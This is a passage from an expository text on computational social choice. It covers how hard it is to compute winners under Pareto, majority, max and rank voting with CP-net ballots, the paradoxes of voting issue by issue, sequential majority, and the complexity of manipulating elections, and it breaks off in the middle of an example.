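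When there is one voter, only that voter's favourite candidate is Pareto optimal, so checking whether a candidate is optimal takes one lookup per issue. With two voters, the check is co-NP-complete. Lukasiewicz and Malizia prove this with two copies, A and B, of the ballot that encodes a logical formula φ. On the first voter's ballot, a chain can change the issues of copy B only after every clause issue in copy A has changed to yes. The second voter's ballot has the same rule with A and B swapped. The candidate being checked has the value no on every issue.

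If φ is satisfiable, a chain for the first voter can go through A and then B, and a chain for the second can go through B and then A. Both reach the same better candidate, so the original candidate is not optimal. If φ is not satisfiable, every improvement for the first voter changes something in A but nothing in B, and the reverse holds for the second voter, so no candidate is better for both.

The other Pareto questions are easy because they do not need a dominance test. A Pareto-optimal candidate always exists, since no rival can be better for a voter than that voter's own favourite. A Pareto optimum exists exactly when all voters have the same favourite, which can be checked with one forward sweep per ballot. However, these answers are not very useful to a group, because any voter's favourite is Pareto optimal and a Pareto optimum exists only when the voters already agree on a favourite.

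### Majority voting

The complexity of each majority question follows from the evidence needed to answer it. The table shows each question as a series of "there is" and "for every" conditions.

| Question | Logical form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does p beat q? | There are chains in favour of p on more than half of the ballots | NP-complete |
| Is p optimal? | For every rival and every set of chains, the chains do not give the rival a majority | co-NP-complete |
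| Is there an optimal candidate? | There is a candidate such that, for every rival and every set of chains, the chains do not give the rival a majority | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is p the optimum? | For every rival, there are chains that give p a majority over it | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

The second and fourth questions differ in what it takes to prove that the answer is no. To prove that p is not optimal, it is enough to name a rival and the chains that give it a majority. This requires only a "there is" statement, so the problem stays in co-NP. To prove that p is not the optimum, one must name a rival that p fails to beat and also show that there are not enough chains in favour of p. The second part is a "for every" statement, which adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy.

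The proof that checking an optimum is Π₂ᵖ-hard needs only three voters. It starts from a formula φ whose variables form two groups, X and Y, and asks whether, for every choice of values for X, some choice for Y makes φ true. This question is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Lukasiewicz and Malizia build an election with a target candidate t and one rival for each choice of values for X:

- Voter 1 has a variant of the formula ballot, and prefers t to such a rival exactly when some choice for Y makes φ true.
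- Voter 2 prefers t to every other candidate.
- Voter 3 does not prefer t to any of these rivals.

Two of the three voters make a majority, so t beats the rival exactly when voter 1 joins voter 2 in preferring t. Suppose φ is "x or y", with x in the first group and y in the second. Setting y to true makes φ true whatever x is, so t is the optimum. If φ is instead "x and y", it is false whenever x is false, whatever y is. Only voter 2 then prefers t to the rival that sets x to false, so t is not the optimum. The construction ensures that the remaining candidates never change the answer.

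Three is the smallest number of voters for which this result can hold. With two, a majority means both voters, so majority voting is the same as Pareto voting and the optimum is easy to check.

To show that it is hard to decide whether an optimal candidate exists, Lukasiewicz and Malizia construct an election with six voters. A candidate that does not encode values for X always loses to some rival, and one that does loses exactly when some choice for Y makes φ true. An optimal candidate therefore exists exactly when some choice for X makes φ false for every choice for Y, and deciding whether such a choice for X exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

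### Elections in which every candidate loses

The existence question would be trivial if a majority-optimal candidate always existed. Rossi and colleagues thought that one did, because two candidates can never majority-dominate each other. But that only rules out cycles of two candidates. Lukasiewicz and Malizia give a counterexample with four voters and two issues. With the pool and the court as the issues, it looks like this:

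| Voter | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | court only | both | pool only |
| 2 | court only | both | pool only | neither |
| 3 | both | pool only | neither | court only |
| 4 | pool only | neither | court only | both |

Each ranking follows from an acyclic CP-net in which one issue depends on the other. "Neither" beats "court only", "court only" beats "both", "both" beats "pool only", and "pool only" beats "neither", each by three votes to one. Every candidate loses to another, so none is majority optimal.

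Deciding whether an election has a majority optimum is also Π₂ᵖ-hard, but its exact complexity class is open. The answer is yes when there is an optimal candidate and every optimal candidate is the optimum. The first condition has the Σ₂ᵖ form and the second the Π₂ᵖ form, so the problem belongs to D₂ᵖ, the class of problems that combine the two in this way. D₂ᵖ contains both Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ. In 2022, Lukasiewicz and Malizia still placed the problem between Π₂ᵖ and D₂ᵖ.

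### The same questions with explicit ballots

If each ballot listed every pair of candidates on which the voter has a preference, a program could answer all these questions by going through the pairs. With ten issues and five voters, it would look up 523,776 pairs on each ballot, or about 2.6 million in total. The number of lookups per ballot grows with the square of the number of candidates, so the running time is polynomial in the length of the explicit input. The NP-, co-NP- and second-level hardness results are therefore all cases of inflated hardness. Lukasiewicz and Malizia call the lower complexity for explicit ballots artificial, because the input is huge and still takes a long time to process.

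Rossi and colleagues proposed brute-force methods for CP-nets that compare candidates in the same way. On compact ballots these methods take exponential time, and each comparison may also need an exponential search. Before Lukasiewicz and Malizia's work, exponential time was the only upper bound for most of the questions, and nobody had proved a lower bound beyond the difficulty of dominance. Lukasiewicz and Malizia showed that the problems are hard but lie in the lower levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a much tighter upper bound than exponential time.

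### Max voting

Voters who find two candidates incomparable make a majority harder to reach, so Rossi and colleagues also defined a weaker requirement. One candidate max-dominates another if more voters prefer it than prefer the other, and more prefer it than find the two incomparable.

Suppose Deborah joins the three diners. She prefers fish to meat and red wine to white, whatever the other choice. Alice and Chuck prefer meat with red to fish with white, Bob prefers the reverse, and Deborah's preferences don't rank the two. Two votes out of four are not a majority, so both dinners are majority optimal and there is no majority optimum. Max voting follows the largest group, here the two voters who prefer meat with red, so that dinner wins the comparison. It also wins its other two comparisons, which makes it the max optimum.

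Any candidate that wins a contest by majority also wins it under max voting, so max voting decides at least as many pairs. But finding enough supporters for one candidate no longer decides the contest, because a program has to compare the sizes of the groups of voters. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2022) find these sizes by binary search, asking questions of the form "do at least k voters prefer p?", each of which is in NP. With 1,000 voters, ten such questions determine how many prefer p, and ten more determine how many prefer the rival. Max dominance is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of questions to an NP solver. The hardness result requires the number of voters to be unbounded, because a constant number of questions would be enough for a fixed number of voters.

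Exact counting also changes when a rival fails to beat p. Suppose that four out of ten voters prefer the rival. Under majority voting, the rival fails whatever the other six prefer. Under max voting, it fails only if at least four voters prefer p or at least four find the two incomparable. Showing that four voters prefer p requires four chains, so "p is optimal" takes the form "for every rival there are chains …", and checking it is Π₂ᵖ-complete under max voting, compared with co-NP-complete under majority voting.

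Asking whether any max-optimal candidate exists adds another "there is" at the front, giving "there is a candidate such that for every rival there are chains …". Problems at the third level of the polynomial hierarchy have this form. Malizia proved in 2018 that the problem is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, which had been an open question, and the 2022 paper shows that it is already this hard with eight voters. Checking whether a given candidate is max-optimal is hard with only four voters. With three or fewer, max and majority voting always give the same result.

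### Rank voting

Rank voting avoids incomparable pairs. A candidate's rank on a ballot is the number of flips in the shortest improving chain from it to the voter's favourite, and the candidate with the lowest total rank wins. Rossi and colleagues computed ranks by working outwards from the favourite through all the candidates, which takes exponential time.

Lukasiewicz and Malizia showed that this search is unnecessary. A candidate's rank is the number of issues on which it differs from the voter's favourite, because each of those issues has to change at least once and a forward sweep changes each exactly once. The total rank is therefore a sum over issues, and a program can minimise it by giving each issue the value that most voters' favourites have. With 100 voters and 40 issues, this takes 100 forward sweeps and 40 counts.

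The rule is fast because it uses only the favourites on the ballots, but it can contradict preferences that voters have stated. Bob prefers meat with red to fish with red, but the rule ranks fish with red higher because it differs from his favourite in one issue, while meat with red differs in two.

Rank voting can choose a candidate even when every voter prefers the same alternative. Suppose three voters decide whether to build a pool, a court and a library, and each objects to a different facility. Each voter wants the other two facilities if the one they object to is not built, and neither of them if it is. Each facility appears in two of the three favourites, so rank voting builds all three. Yet every voter would rather build nothing, because, starting from all three, each voter's statements favour removing the two other facilities and then the one the voter objects to. Rossi and colleagues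 state that a rank-optimal candidate is always Pareto optimal, but the rank winner here is not.

The table gives the results for all four schemes. P-complete problems are the hardest in P, like evaluating a logic circuit.

| Question | Pareto | Majority | Max | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does p beat q? | NP-complete | NP-complete | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | P-complete |
| Is p optimal? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | P-complete |
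| Is there an optimal candidate? | always | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete | always |
| Is p the optimum? | logarithmic memory | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | P-complete |
| Is there an optimum? | P-complete | Π₂ᵖ-hard, in D₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ-hard, in Σ₃ᵖ | P-complete |

Rossi and colleagues' fifth scheme puts the voters in order of importance and follows the first one who is not indifferent. When every voter ranks every issue, no voter is indifferent, so the first voter decides everything.

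### Searching for majority winners

These classes describe the worst inputs, and a program may still find majority winners in smaller or more typical elections. Li, Vo and Kowalczyk's *Majority-rule-based preference aggregation on multi-attribute domains with CP-nets* (2011) describes MajCP, a program that leaves most of the search to a SAT solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true.

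MajCP starts with candidates that differ in one issue, because a single table row on each ballot shows which of the two the voter prefers. A majority-optimal candidate cannot lose to any of these neighbours. For each issue, the program therefore requires the candidate to have yes if a majority of the voters prefer yes given the candidate's other values, and no if a majority prefer no. In Li and colleagues' example with four voters, voters 2 and 3 always prefer yes on issue 1. Voter 1 prefers yes if issues 2 and 4 have the same value, and voter 4 prefers yes only if issue 2 is yes and issue 4 is no. At least three of the four voters therefore prefer yes exactly when issue 2 is yes or issue 4 is no. Together with the conditions for the other three issues, this leaves only one of the 16 candidates.

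A candidate that passes this test may still lose to one that differs from it on several issues. Suppose one voter ranks the options, from best to worst, as "neither", "court only", "both", "pool only". A second ranks them "neither", "pool only", "both", "court only", and a third likes "both" best. "Both" beats "pool only" and "court only" by two votes to one, but loses to "neither" by the same margin. MajCP therefore has a second step that compares each remaining candidate with all the others and drops those that lose.

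The solver looks for a candidate in the first step, and the second step checks it against every rival, which matches the two parts of the Σ₂ᵖ question. The program also accepts cyclic nets. In the town where four of the five voters want exactly one facility, the first step leaves "pool only" and "court only". Both pass the second step because no ballot has a chain between them.

Li and colleagues compared MajCP with a brute-force program on random elections with 5 or 15 voters and two to ten issues. Each issue had at most six parents on any ballot, and they ran 5,000 elections for each combination of voters and issues. With ten issues, MajCP was more than a thousand times faster on average. They also ran 100 elections with 11 issues for each number of voters. Brute force took more than 5,000 seconds on average with 5 voters and more than 9,000 seconds with 15, while MajCP took about 10 and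 15 seconds.

In many elections, no candidate passed even the first step:

| Issues | Share with 5 voters | Share with 15 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 22.2% |
| 8 | 22.1% | 25.4% |
| 10 | 24.5% | 27.9% |

These elections have no majority-optimal candidate, so cycles like the one with the pool and the court are not isolated cases, at least among random ballots. The true share of such elections is probably higher, because the second step can also eliminate every remaining candidate.

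When no candidate passed the first step, MajCP finished within 0.04 seconds, even with ten issues and 15 voters, so the second step must take up nearly all of its running time in the other elections. With 11 issues and 5 voters, checking one candidate against its 2,047 rivals can take more than 10,000 dominance tests, and each added issue doubles the number of rivals. The SAT solver avoids most of the search for candidates but does not speed up these tests. An election with 11 issues is also small enough for a computer to list all 2,048 candidates, so the experiments do not show how the method would perform with 30 or 40 issues, where compact ballots are most useful.

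Other programs use the same approach. Lukasiewicz and Malizia mention both a SAT-based method for finding Pareto-optimal candidates and an extension of the two-step search to issues with more than two values and to incomplete nets.

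## Voting issue by issue

MajCP spends nearly all its time comparing whole candidates. A group can avoid these comparisons by voting on one issue at a time, as Californians do with their propositions. With 40 issues, it holds 40 small votes instead of choosing among 1.1 trillion candidates. This is fast, but it can elect a candidate that nobody wanted.

### A winner without a single vote

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, showed that when voters answer yes or no to three propositions, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose. Brams and colleagues give an example with 13 Americans who elect a president, a senator and a representative, each a Democrat (D) or a Republican (R):

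| Ballot | DDD | DDR | DRD | RDD | DRR | RDR | RRD | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The Republican wins the presidency by seven votes to six, and the Democrats win the other two offices by the same margin. The result is RDD, the only combination that nobody chose. With four offices, the winning combination can also be the exact opposite of the most popular one. Suppose two voters choose DDDR, two DDRD, two DRDD, two RDDD and three RRRR. The Democrat wins each office by six votes to five, so the result is DDDD, which nobody chose, even though RRRR has the most votes.

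Brams and colleagues also studied the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County on 28 state propositions in 1990. No voter had chosen the combination that won in the county, which is hardly surprising given 268 million possible combinations. Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot make a fairer test because they allow only eight combinations. The county's majorities approved two of them and rejected the third, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen and that ranked fifth. About 26% had voted for all three measures and 25% against all three.

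The paradox concerns only how the result compares with the voters' favourites, so it does not prove that voters would have preferred a different result. Brams and colleagues show that the issue-by-issue winner has the highest total score when each ballot gives a candidate one point for every issue on which the two agree and takes away one point for every issue on which they differ. It is also the winner under rank voting, which picks the candidate with the fewest differences from the voters' favourites.

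### Deciding the issues in turn

Conditional preferences cause a second problem, because a voter who is asked about the pool has to guess what will happen to the court. Announcing each result before the next vote still leaves voters guessing about later issues. Lang and Xia give an example with three issues, A, B and C, which works with as few as three voters. Voter 1's favourite is A and B without C, voter 2's is A and C without B, and voter 3's is B and C without A. On each issue, they vote for the option that keeps their best remaining candidate possible. A passes with the votes of voters 1 and 2, B with voters 1 and 3, and C with voters 2 and 3. Voter 1 ranks the result, in which all three pass, last and voter 2 ranks it second to last. All three voters prefer any of the four candidates without A to this result.

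The first vote went wrong because the voters' preferences on A depended on B and C, which were still open. Lang and Xia therefore require an order O of the issues in which no voter's preference on an issue depends on a later one. A profile that meets this condition is O-legal. Voters may have different dependency graphs, as long as every arrow points forward in O. Such an order exists exactly when the graph combining all the voters' arrows has no cycle, which a program can check.

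For O-legal profiles, Lang (2006), in *Vote and aggregation in combinatorial domains with structured preferences*, proposed voting on the issues in the order O and fixing each result before the next vote. If every issue has two values and each vote goes by majority, this is sequential majority. One of Lang's examples has 12 voters and two issues, which can stand for the pool and the court:

| Voters | Pool? | Court, if there is a pool? | Court, if there is no pool? | Full ranking |
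|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | both, court only, pool only, neither |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | pool only, both, court only, neither |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | court only, neither, both, pool only |
| 2 | no | no | yes | court only, neither, pool only, both |

Five voters' preferences about the court depend on whether the pool is built, and no voter's preference about the pool depends on the court, so the profile is O-legal for the order pool, court. The pool wins by seven votes to five. The voters then vote on the court knowing that there will be a pool, and the court also wins by seven to five, so the town builds both.

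The program looked up one row for each voter on each issue, 24 in total. With 100 voters and 40 issues it needs 4,000 lookups, as many as plurality needs to find the voters' favourites. With n voters and m issues it takes about n × m steps, however long the tables are. In a live vote, nobody has to fill in a table, because each voter answers only the 40 questions that arise.

The last column of the table did not affect the result. Lang and Xia prove that two profiles of full rankings with the same CP-nets always have the same sequential winner. They also prove that every order that fits the profile gives the same winner, so a chair gains nothing by choosing among these orders when voters are honest.

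Sequential majority is a separate voting rule, not a shortcut for computing a familiar one. In the example, "court only" has five first places and no last places, while "both" has four first places and two last places. "Court only" scores more than "both" under plurality, Borda, veto and every other rule that awards points by position in each voter's ranking. Lang concludes that no such rule can be computed issue by issue. There is still a good case for the sequential winner, "both", because it beats each of its three rivals by seven votes to five.

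### What the speed costs

Suppose three voters are deciding whether to build a pool, a court and a library, and each wants a different one and nothing else. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, their favourites are 100, 010 and 001. No voter's preference on one issue depends on another, so the CP-nets have no arrows and the profile is O-legal for every order. Each facility loses by two votes to one, so sequential majority elects 000 and nothing is built.

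All three voters may nevertheless prefer 111, the candidate with all three facilities, to the winner, 000. For the voter who wants the pool, 111 is right only on the pool, and 000 is right only on the other two issues. No chain of improving flips leads from either candidate to the other, so they are incomparable in the voter's CP-net. If having the pool matters more to this voter than avoiding the other two facilities, the voter ranks 111 above 000. The same can hold for the other two voters and their own facilities.

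The ballots are equally consistent with all three voters preferring 000. The two situations produce identical CP-nets, so a rule that uses only the nets cannot distinguish them. A Pareto vote on the mCP-net would not reveal the problem either, because no voter's cp-statements support 111 over 000.

The loss grows with the number of issues. If a voter agrees with the winner on h unconditional issues, the net only requires the voter to rank the winner above the 2^h − 1 candidates that replace some of those h values with worse ones, and all the others may rank higher. A majority on every issue guarantees only that the average voter agrees with the winner on more than half of the issues. With 20 issues and enough voters, every voter can agree with the winner on just 11, and so may rank the winner above as few as 2,047 of the 1,048,575 other candidates. Conitzer and Xia, in *Paradoxes of Multiple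 Elections* (2012), use profiles of this kind in which every voter also prefers the winner's opposite to the winner, as in the town with the three facilities.

### A shared order of importance

The loss disappears if every voter ranks the candidates lexicographically in the common order O, meaning that the earliest issue on which two candidates differ always decides between them. Lang and Xia prove that the sequential winner then beats every rival in a pairwise majority contest. Any rival agrees with the winner on every issue before the first one on which they differ. Given those shared values, a majority voted for the winner's value on that issue. Since the first difference decides, each voter in that majority prefers the winner to the rival.

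Suppose everyone in the town cares most about the pool, then the court, then the library. The voters who want only the court or only the library both prefer to have no pool, so they rank 000 above 111, and 000 wins by two votes to one. The relative importance of the issues has changed, but these CP-nets are the same as before because they do not record it. O-legality restricts only the dependencies between issues, so voters can still disagree about which issue matters most.

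When voters do disagree, part of the guarantee survives. If some candidate beats every rival, sequential majority elects it, because such a candidate also beats the rivals that differ from it on a single issue, and the votes in each round are the same as in those contests. But the sequential winner need not beat every rival. Lang gives an example with five voters and two independent issues:

- Two voters rank the options "pool only", "neither", "both", "court only".
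- One voter ranks them "both", "pool only", "court only", "neither".
- Two voters rank them "court only", "neither", "both", "pool only".

The pool and the court each win by three votes to two, so the town builds both. Yet voters prefer building neither to building both by four votes to one. However, sequential majority never elects a candidate that loses to every rival, because the winner always beats the candidate that differs from it only on the last issue.

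### An easier question

A sequential vote on m binary issues amounts to m pairwise contests. For each issue, a majority prefers the winner to the candidate that differs from it only on that issue. With 40 issues, the winner has about 1.1 trillion opponents, and the vote compares it with only 40 of them.

MajCP's first step applies the same test to find a candidate that does not lose to any of its neighbours. For an O-legal profile with an odd number of voters, only the sequential winner passes, so no other candidate can be majority optimal. The Σ₂ᵖ question of whether a majority-optimal candidate exists therefore becomes the co-NP question of whether any rival beats the sequential winner. MajCP's second step tries to answer that question, while sequential majority skips it.

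Sequential majority is easy to compute, but this doesn't make it easy to find a candidate that the voters collectively rank highly, which is a different question. Finding the candidate that wins the votes on the issues in turn takes one lookup per voter per issue, or n × m in total. Deciding whether a majority prefers p to q remains NP-complete on the same ballots, because a single voter with an acyclic net already forms an O-legal profile. Adding each voter's order of importance over the issues would make that comparison easy, but confirming that a candidate beats every rival is then co-NP-hard when the orders differ.

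The replacement is harmless when all voters rank lexicographically in O, because the results of the examined contests then determine the results of the unexamined ones. An election office that has only the CP-nets cannot check whether all voters rank this way.

### How close the result comes to familiar rules

Conitzer and Xia measured how much voting issue by issue can worsen the outcome. They take a voting rule that elects the candidate with the best score, divide the best score by the sequential winner's, and ask how large this ratio can get. If the profile is only O-legal, the ratio can be discouragingly large, and it can be almost as large when voters have no conditional preferences.

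Under Borda, the ratio can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of candidates. With 20 issues, the worst-case ratio is between 256 and 1,024. Under k-approval, the sequential winner may have no points even if every voter approves 99.8% of the candidates, because every voter may rank it in the remaining 0.2%. Under Copeland, which counts pairwise victories, the sequential winner may win only the 20 contests that the voting procedure guarantees, while some candidate always wins at least half of its contests.

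The picture changes if the voters also rank lexicographically in the common order:

| Rule | O-legal profile | Lexicographic in O |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | ratio up to order 2^(m/2) | at most about 1.5 |
| Copeland | up to order 2^m/m | same winner |
| k-approval, k below a quarter of the candidates | possibly no points | possibly no points |
| k-approval, k half of the candidates or more | possibly no points, unless k is nearly all | bounded by a constant |

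In a lexicographic profile, the winner is guaranteed an approval only if k is at least a quarter of the number of alternatives. More than half of the voters agree with the winner on the first issue and more than half on the second, so at least one voter agrees on both and ranks the winner in the top quarter. If k is smaller, the few voters who agree on the first two issues may all disagree on the next ones, leaving the winner with no approvals even though it beats every rival in a pairwise contest.

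Such ratios, and therefore how well sequential voting seems to approximate maximin, depend on how one defines the score. The maximin rule elects the candidate whose worst pairwise contest is the least bad, and the winner is the same whether one counts the votes against the candidate in that contest or the votes for it. In the three-facility town, 000 may have three votes against it and none for it in its contest with 111. Conitzer and Xia report that the sequential winner's score is always less than twice the best score if one counts votes against, but that the ratio can be infinite if one counts votes for, because the winner's score can be zero when the best score is positive.

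### How many elections fit one order

With two yes/no issues, 12 of the 24 possible rankings fit the order pool, then court. In eight of them, neither issue depends on the other, and in four, the preference about the court depends on the pool. Lang and Xia extend the count to a yes/no issue followed by an issue with k values. Of the (2k)! rankings, 2 × (2k)!/2^k fit the order, and at most 2 × (k!)² have no dependencies in either direction. With ten values, O-legality excludes 511 of every 512 rankings, but it is a much weaker requirement than independence, since at least 180 times as many rankings meet it.

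The share of rankings that fit a given order of issues shrinks quickly as issues are added. The proof by Xia and colleagues that few rankings fit any acyclic net also shows that at most 1/2^(2^(m−2)) of rankings fit one given order of m issues. The share is exactly a half for two issues and at most one in 65,536 for six. Every voter must also fit the same order. If ten voters each drew a random ranking of the town's four options, they would all fit the order pool, court in about one election in 1,024.

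Voters are unlikely to have random rankings, and Lang and Xia argue that many decisions have a natural order. People choose a main course before a wine, and an association's members may choose a president before a vice-president and a treasurer. Lang and Xia warn against imposing an order where no natural one exists, because voters would again have to guess. Xia and colleagues are more doubtful, because one voter whose preferences don't fit the order is enough to make the method inapplicable. In the town with five voters, where four want exactly one facility, neither order works.

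### Which properties carry over

A sequential rule can use any voting rule for each issue, for example Borda for an issue with several values. Lang and Xia worked out which properties of these local rules pass to the whole:

| Property | Meaning | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Swapping voters changes nothing | Yes |
| Consistency | If two separate electorates elect the same candidate, so does their union | Yes |
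| Strong monotonicity | If voters raise some candidates, the new winner is the old one or one of those raised | Yes |
| Monotonicity | If voters raise only the winner, it still wins | Needs only the last issue's rule |
| Neutrality | Renaming the candidates renames the winner in the same way | No |
| Participation | Nobody gets a worse result by voting than by staying at home | No |
| Efficiency | No candidate is better than the winner for every voter | No |

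The odd entry for monotonicity arises because ballots must be O-legal. Changing a voter's preference on any issue before the last changes at least two comparisons that share no candidate, one for each setting of some later issue. Raising a single candidate changes only comparisons that include that candidate, so it can change a preference only on the last issue. Monotonicity therefore depends only on the last rule.

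Voting issue by issue can fail participation, meaning that a voter can get a worse result by voting. Suppose a group chooses a main course and then a wine. The main course is the dish with the most points, with three for a first place, two for a second and none for a third, and the wine is chosen by majority. Voters 1 and 2 prefer meat to fish to pasta, and want red wine with meat and white with anything else. On their own, they get meat with red. Voter 3 prefers fish to pasta to meat, always wants red wine, and cares more about the wine than the food. If voter 3 also votes, fish beats meat by seven points to six, and voters 1 and 2 then choose white wine, so voter 3 gets a meal they like less than meat with red.

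The example of the town that built nothing shows that voting issue by issue can produce an inefficient result. Better local rules would not fix this, according to a theorem by Benoit and Kornhauser that Lang and Xia cite. With three or more issues, separate votes can guarantee an efficient result only if one voter dictates it.

### Dependencies that form a cycle

Xia and colleagues designed a method that accepts every ballot, including cyclic CP-nets and nets that share no common order. The candidates are the corners of a hypercube, and two candidates are neighbours if they differ on exactly one issue. The voters hold a local vote between each pair of neighbours, and an arrow points from the winner to the loser. A second rule then picks the winners from this graph. They favour the Schwartz set, which consists of the groups of candidates that can all reach one another along the arrows and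 that no outside candidate can reach.

In the town with five voters, everyone wants the pool if there is no court, and four of the five reject it if there is one. The votes on the court depend on the pool in the same way. Arrows therefore lead from "pool only" and from "court only" to each of the other two candidates, and the Schwartz set contains just these two. The town avoids building both but still needs a way to choose between the pool and the court. For O-legal profiles, the method elects the sequential winner, because paths lead from it to every other candidate and none lead back.

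One drawback of this generality is inconsistency, since an outcome can win even when every voter prefers another. Suppose three voters all like 111 best. Voter 1 wants the pool in any case, the court only if there is a pool, and the library if there are both but not if there is neither. Voters 2 and 3 follow the same pattern, starting from the court and the library respectively. For each facility, two of the three voters oppose adding it to 000. No arrow therefore leads into 000, so it wins along with 111.

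The other drawback is computation. With 20 issues the hypercube has 10,485,760 pairs of neighbours, and a voter whose every issue depends on all the others has to fill in that many rows. If the voters did so, a program could find the Schwartz set in time roughly proportional to the length of the input. But when the ballots are short, deciding whether a candidate belongs to the set is PSPACE-complete. With a single voter, the graph is that voter's graph of flips, and the answer depends on the long chains that make cyclic nets hard.

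Many elections lie between these extremes, with cycles only inside small groups of issues. Xia and colleagues give an algorithm that splits the issues into such groups and decides the groups in turn. Its running time depends mainly on the number of winners and the number of combinations in the largest group. For 100 voters, 20 issues and one winner, their bound is about 320,000 steps, up to a constant factor, if the issues form ten pairs, and about 22 trillion if they form a single group. The voters' work also grows with group size. In *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, Xia, Lang and Ying measure it by adding up the combinations in each group, which gives 40 for the ten pairs and 1,048,576 for the single group. They note that limiting every group to a constant size is enough to keep the procedure efficient.

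## Manipulation by a voter and control of the voting order

Under sequential majority, a voter can sometimes get a better result by lying, and whoever sets the order of the issues may also be able to influence the result. The difficulty of finding a useful lie is well studied for explicit rankings, where much of it depends on the number of candidates.

### Building a dishonest ballot

*The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) considers a voter who knows all the other ballots and wants a candidate p to win. Its greedy method puts p first, then fills each remaining place in order with any candidate that can go there without preventing p from winning. If no candidate fits the next place, the method reports that p cannot win.

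Suppose three people have already voted on the pool and the court:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | court only | neither | both | pool only |
| 2 | pool only | neither | court only | both |
| 3 | both | pool only | court only | neither |

Under Borda, "pool only" and "court only" have five points each, and "both" and "neither" have four. A fourth voter likes "both" best, then "pool only". An honest ballot would leave those two tied at seven points. The greedy method puts "both" first, giving it seven points. In second place, either single facility would tie with it, but "neither" would reach only six points, so the method puts "neither" second. It then puts "pool only" third and "court only" last, and "both" wins outright.

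The method always finds a winning ballot for p if one exists, provided that the highest score wins and that a candidate's score cannot rise when candidates ranked below it move above it. Suppose the method gets stuck although some ballot B would make p win. Take the unplaced candidate c that B ranks highest. If c took the next free place, only the other unplaced candidates would be below it, and B ranks all of those below c too. So c would score no higher than with B, while p, now ranked first, would score at least as high as with B. Since p wins with B, c would not beat p, and the method could have placed c there. Plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin all meet both conditions.

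The method checks each candidate's score at most once for each place on the ballot, so four candidates need at most 16 checks. Twenty yes/no issues give about a million candidates, which raises the limit to about 1.1 trillion checks and makes the ballot about 20 million bits long. The method still counts as fast because its running time is judged relative to the length of its input, and each of the other voters' explicit rankings is just as long.

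Bartholdi and colleagues also found a rule whose winner is easy to compute but for which manipulation is NP-complete. This rule, second-order Copeland, breaks ties between Copeland winners by adding up the scores of the candidates each has beaten, much as chess federations do in tournaments. Moving p up a ballot can then help p's rivals, so the greedy method no longer works. The proof creates new candidates for every clause and literal of a logical formula, so it needs the number of candidates to be unbounded.

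### Elections with few candidates

If the number of candidates is fixed, a lone manipulator can try every ballot, and with four candidates there are only 24. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, extend this argument to coalitions whose members all have equal weight. It does not matter which member casts which ballot, so the coalition only has to choose how many members cast each ranking. Ten manipulators have 3,003 combinations to try with three candidates and about 93 million with four. For any fixed number of candidates, the count is polynomial in the size of the coalition, but the degree of the polynomial grows very quickly with the number of candidates.

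Weighted votes, such as those of shareholders, can make manipulation hard even with few candidates. Deciding whether a weighted coalition can make p win becomes NP-complete at three candidates under Borda and at four under Copeland and maximin. Under plurality it is always easy, because everyone in the coalition votes for p.

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, prove the Copeland result with an election in which the coalition can affect only the contest between candidates a and b. If either wins that contest, that candidate ties with p, and ties go against the coalition. The coalition must therefore split its weight equally between a and b, and deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete. Two yes/no issues make four candidates, so manipulation can be this hard even with few issues and without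 a compact ballot.

Blocking a candidate is easier under rules that meet the greedy method's conditions. For each rival, the coalition ranks that rival first and the unwanted candidate last, then checks whether the unwanted candidate loses. This takes at most three trials with four candidates, but up to 1,048,575 with 20 yes-or-no issues, because every combination of answers is a candidate.

### Lies that a CP-net cannot express

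The fourth voter's winning lie ranks "neither", the opposite of "both", second. No acyclic CP-net fits such a ranking. If the town accepts only acyclic CP-nets and completes them into full rankings, the voter can choose among 12 nets instead of 24 rankings. Any ballot with "both" on top then gives second place and two points to one of the single facilities, so the voter cannot do better than a tie.

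The same restriction also excludes some honest ballots, including those of the four townspeople who want exactly one facility.

Under plurality, manipulation by a single voter stays easy when ballots are CP-nets. To support a candidate p, the voter submits m unconditional statements, one preferring p's value on each issue, and a program checks the result with one forward sweep per ballot. Under Borda, however, finding the winner is NP-hard when voters have conditional preferences, so a manipulator may be unable even to check whether a lie has worked.

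It is not settled whether finding the lie is even harder for Borda or k-approval on completed CP-nets, or for majority or max voting on mCP-nets, either for one voter or for a coalition. Bartholdi and colleagues assume explicit rankings, as do Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang. Xia's *Computational Voting Theory* (2011) covers both manipulation and CP-nets but classifies the difficulty of manipulation only for explicit rankings.

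### Lying in a sequential vote

Under sequential majority, a voter who wants a particular candidate p to win should vote for p's value on every issue. If p's value loses the first vote even with this support, p cannot win. If it wins, the other voters' preferences on the next issue follow from their CP-nets, and the same reasoning applies. Checking whether p can win therefore takes about n × m lookups. The same method works for a coalition, weighted or not, because each round has only two options and the members never need to split their votes.

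It is harder to find out whether any lie would help. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, give an example with three residents who vote on the pool and then on the court:

- Voter 1 ranks the options both, court only, pool only, neither.
- Voter 2 ranks them pool only, both, court only, neither.
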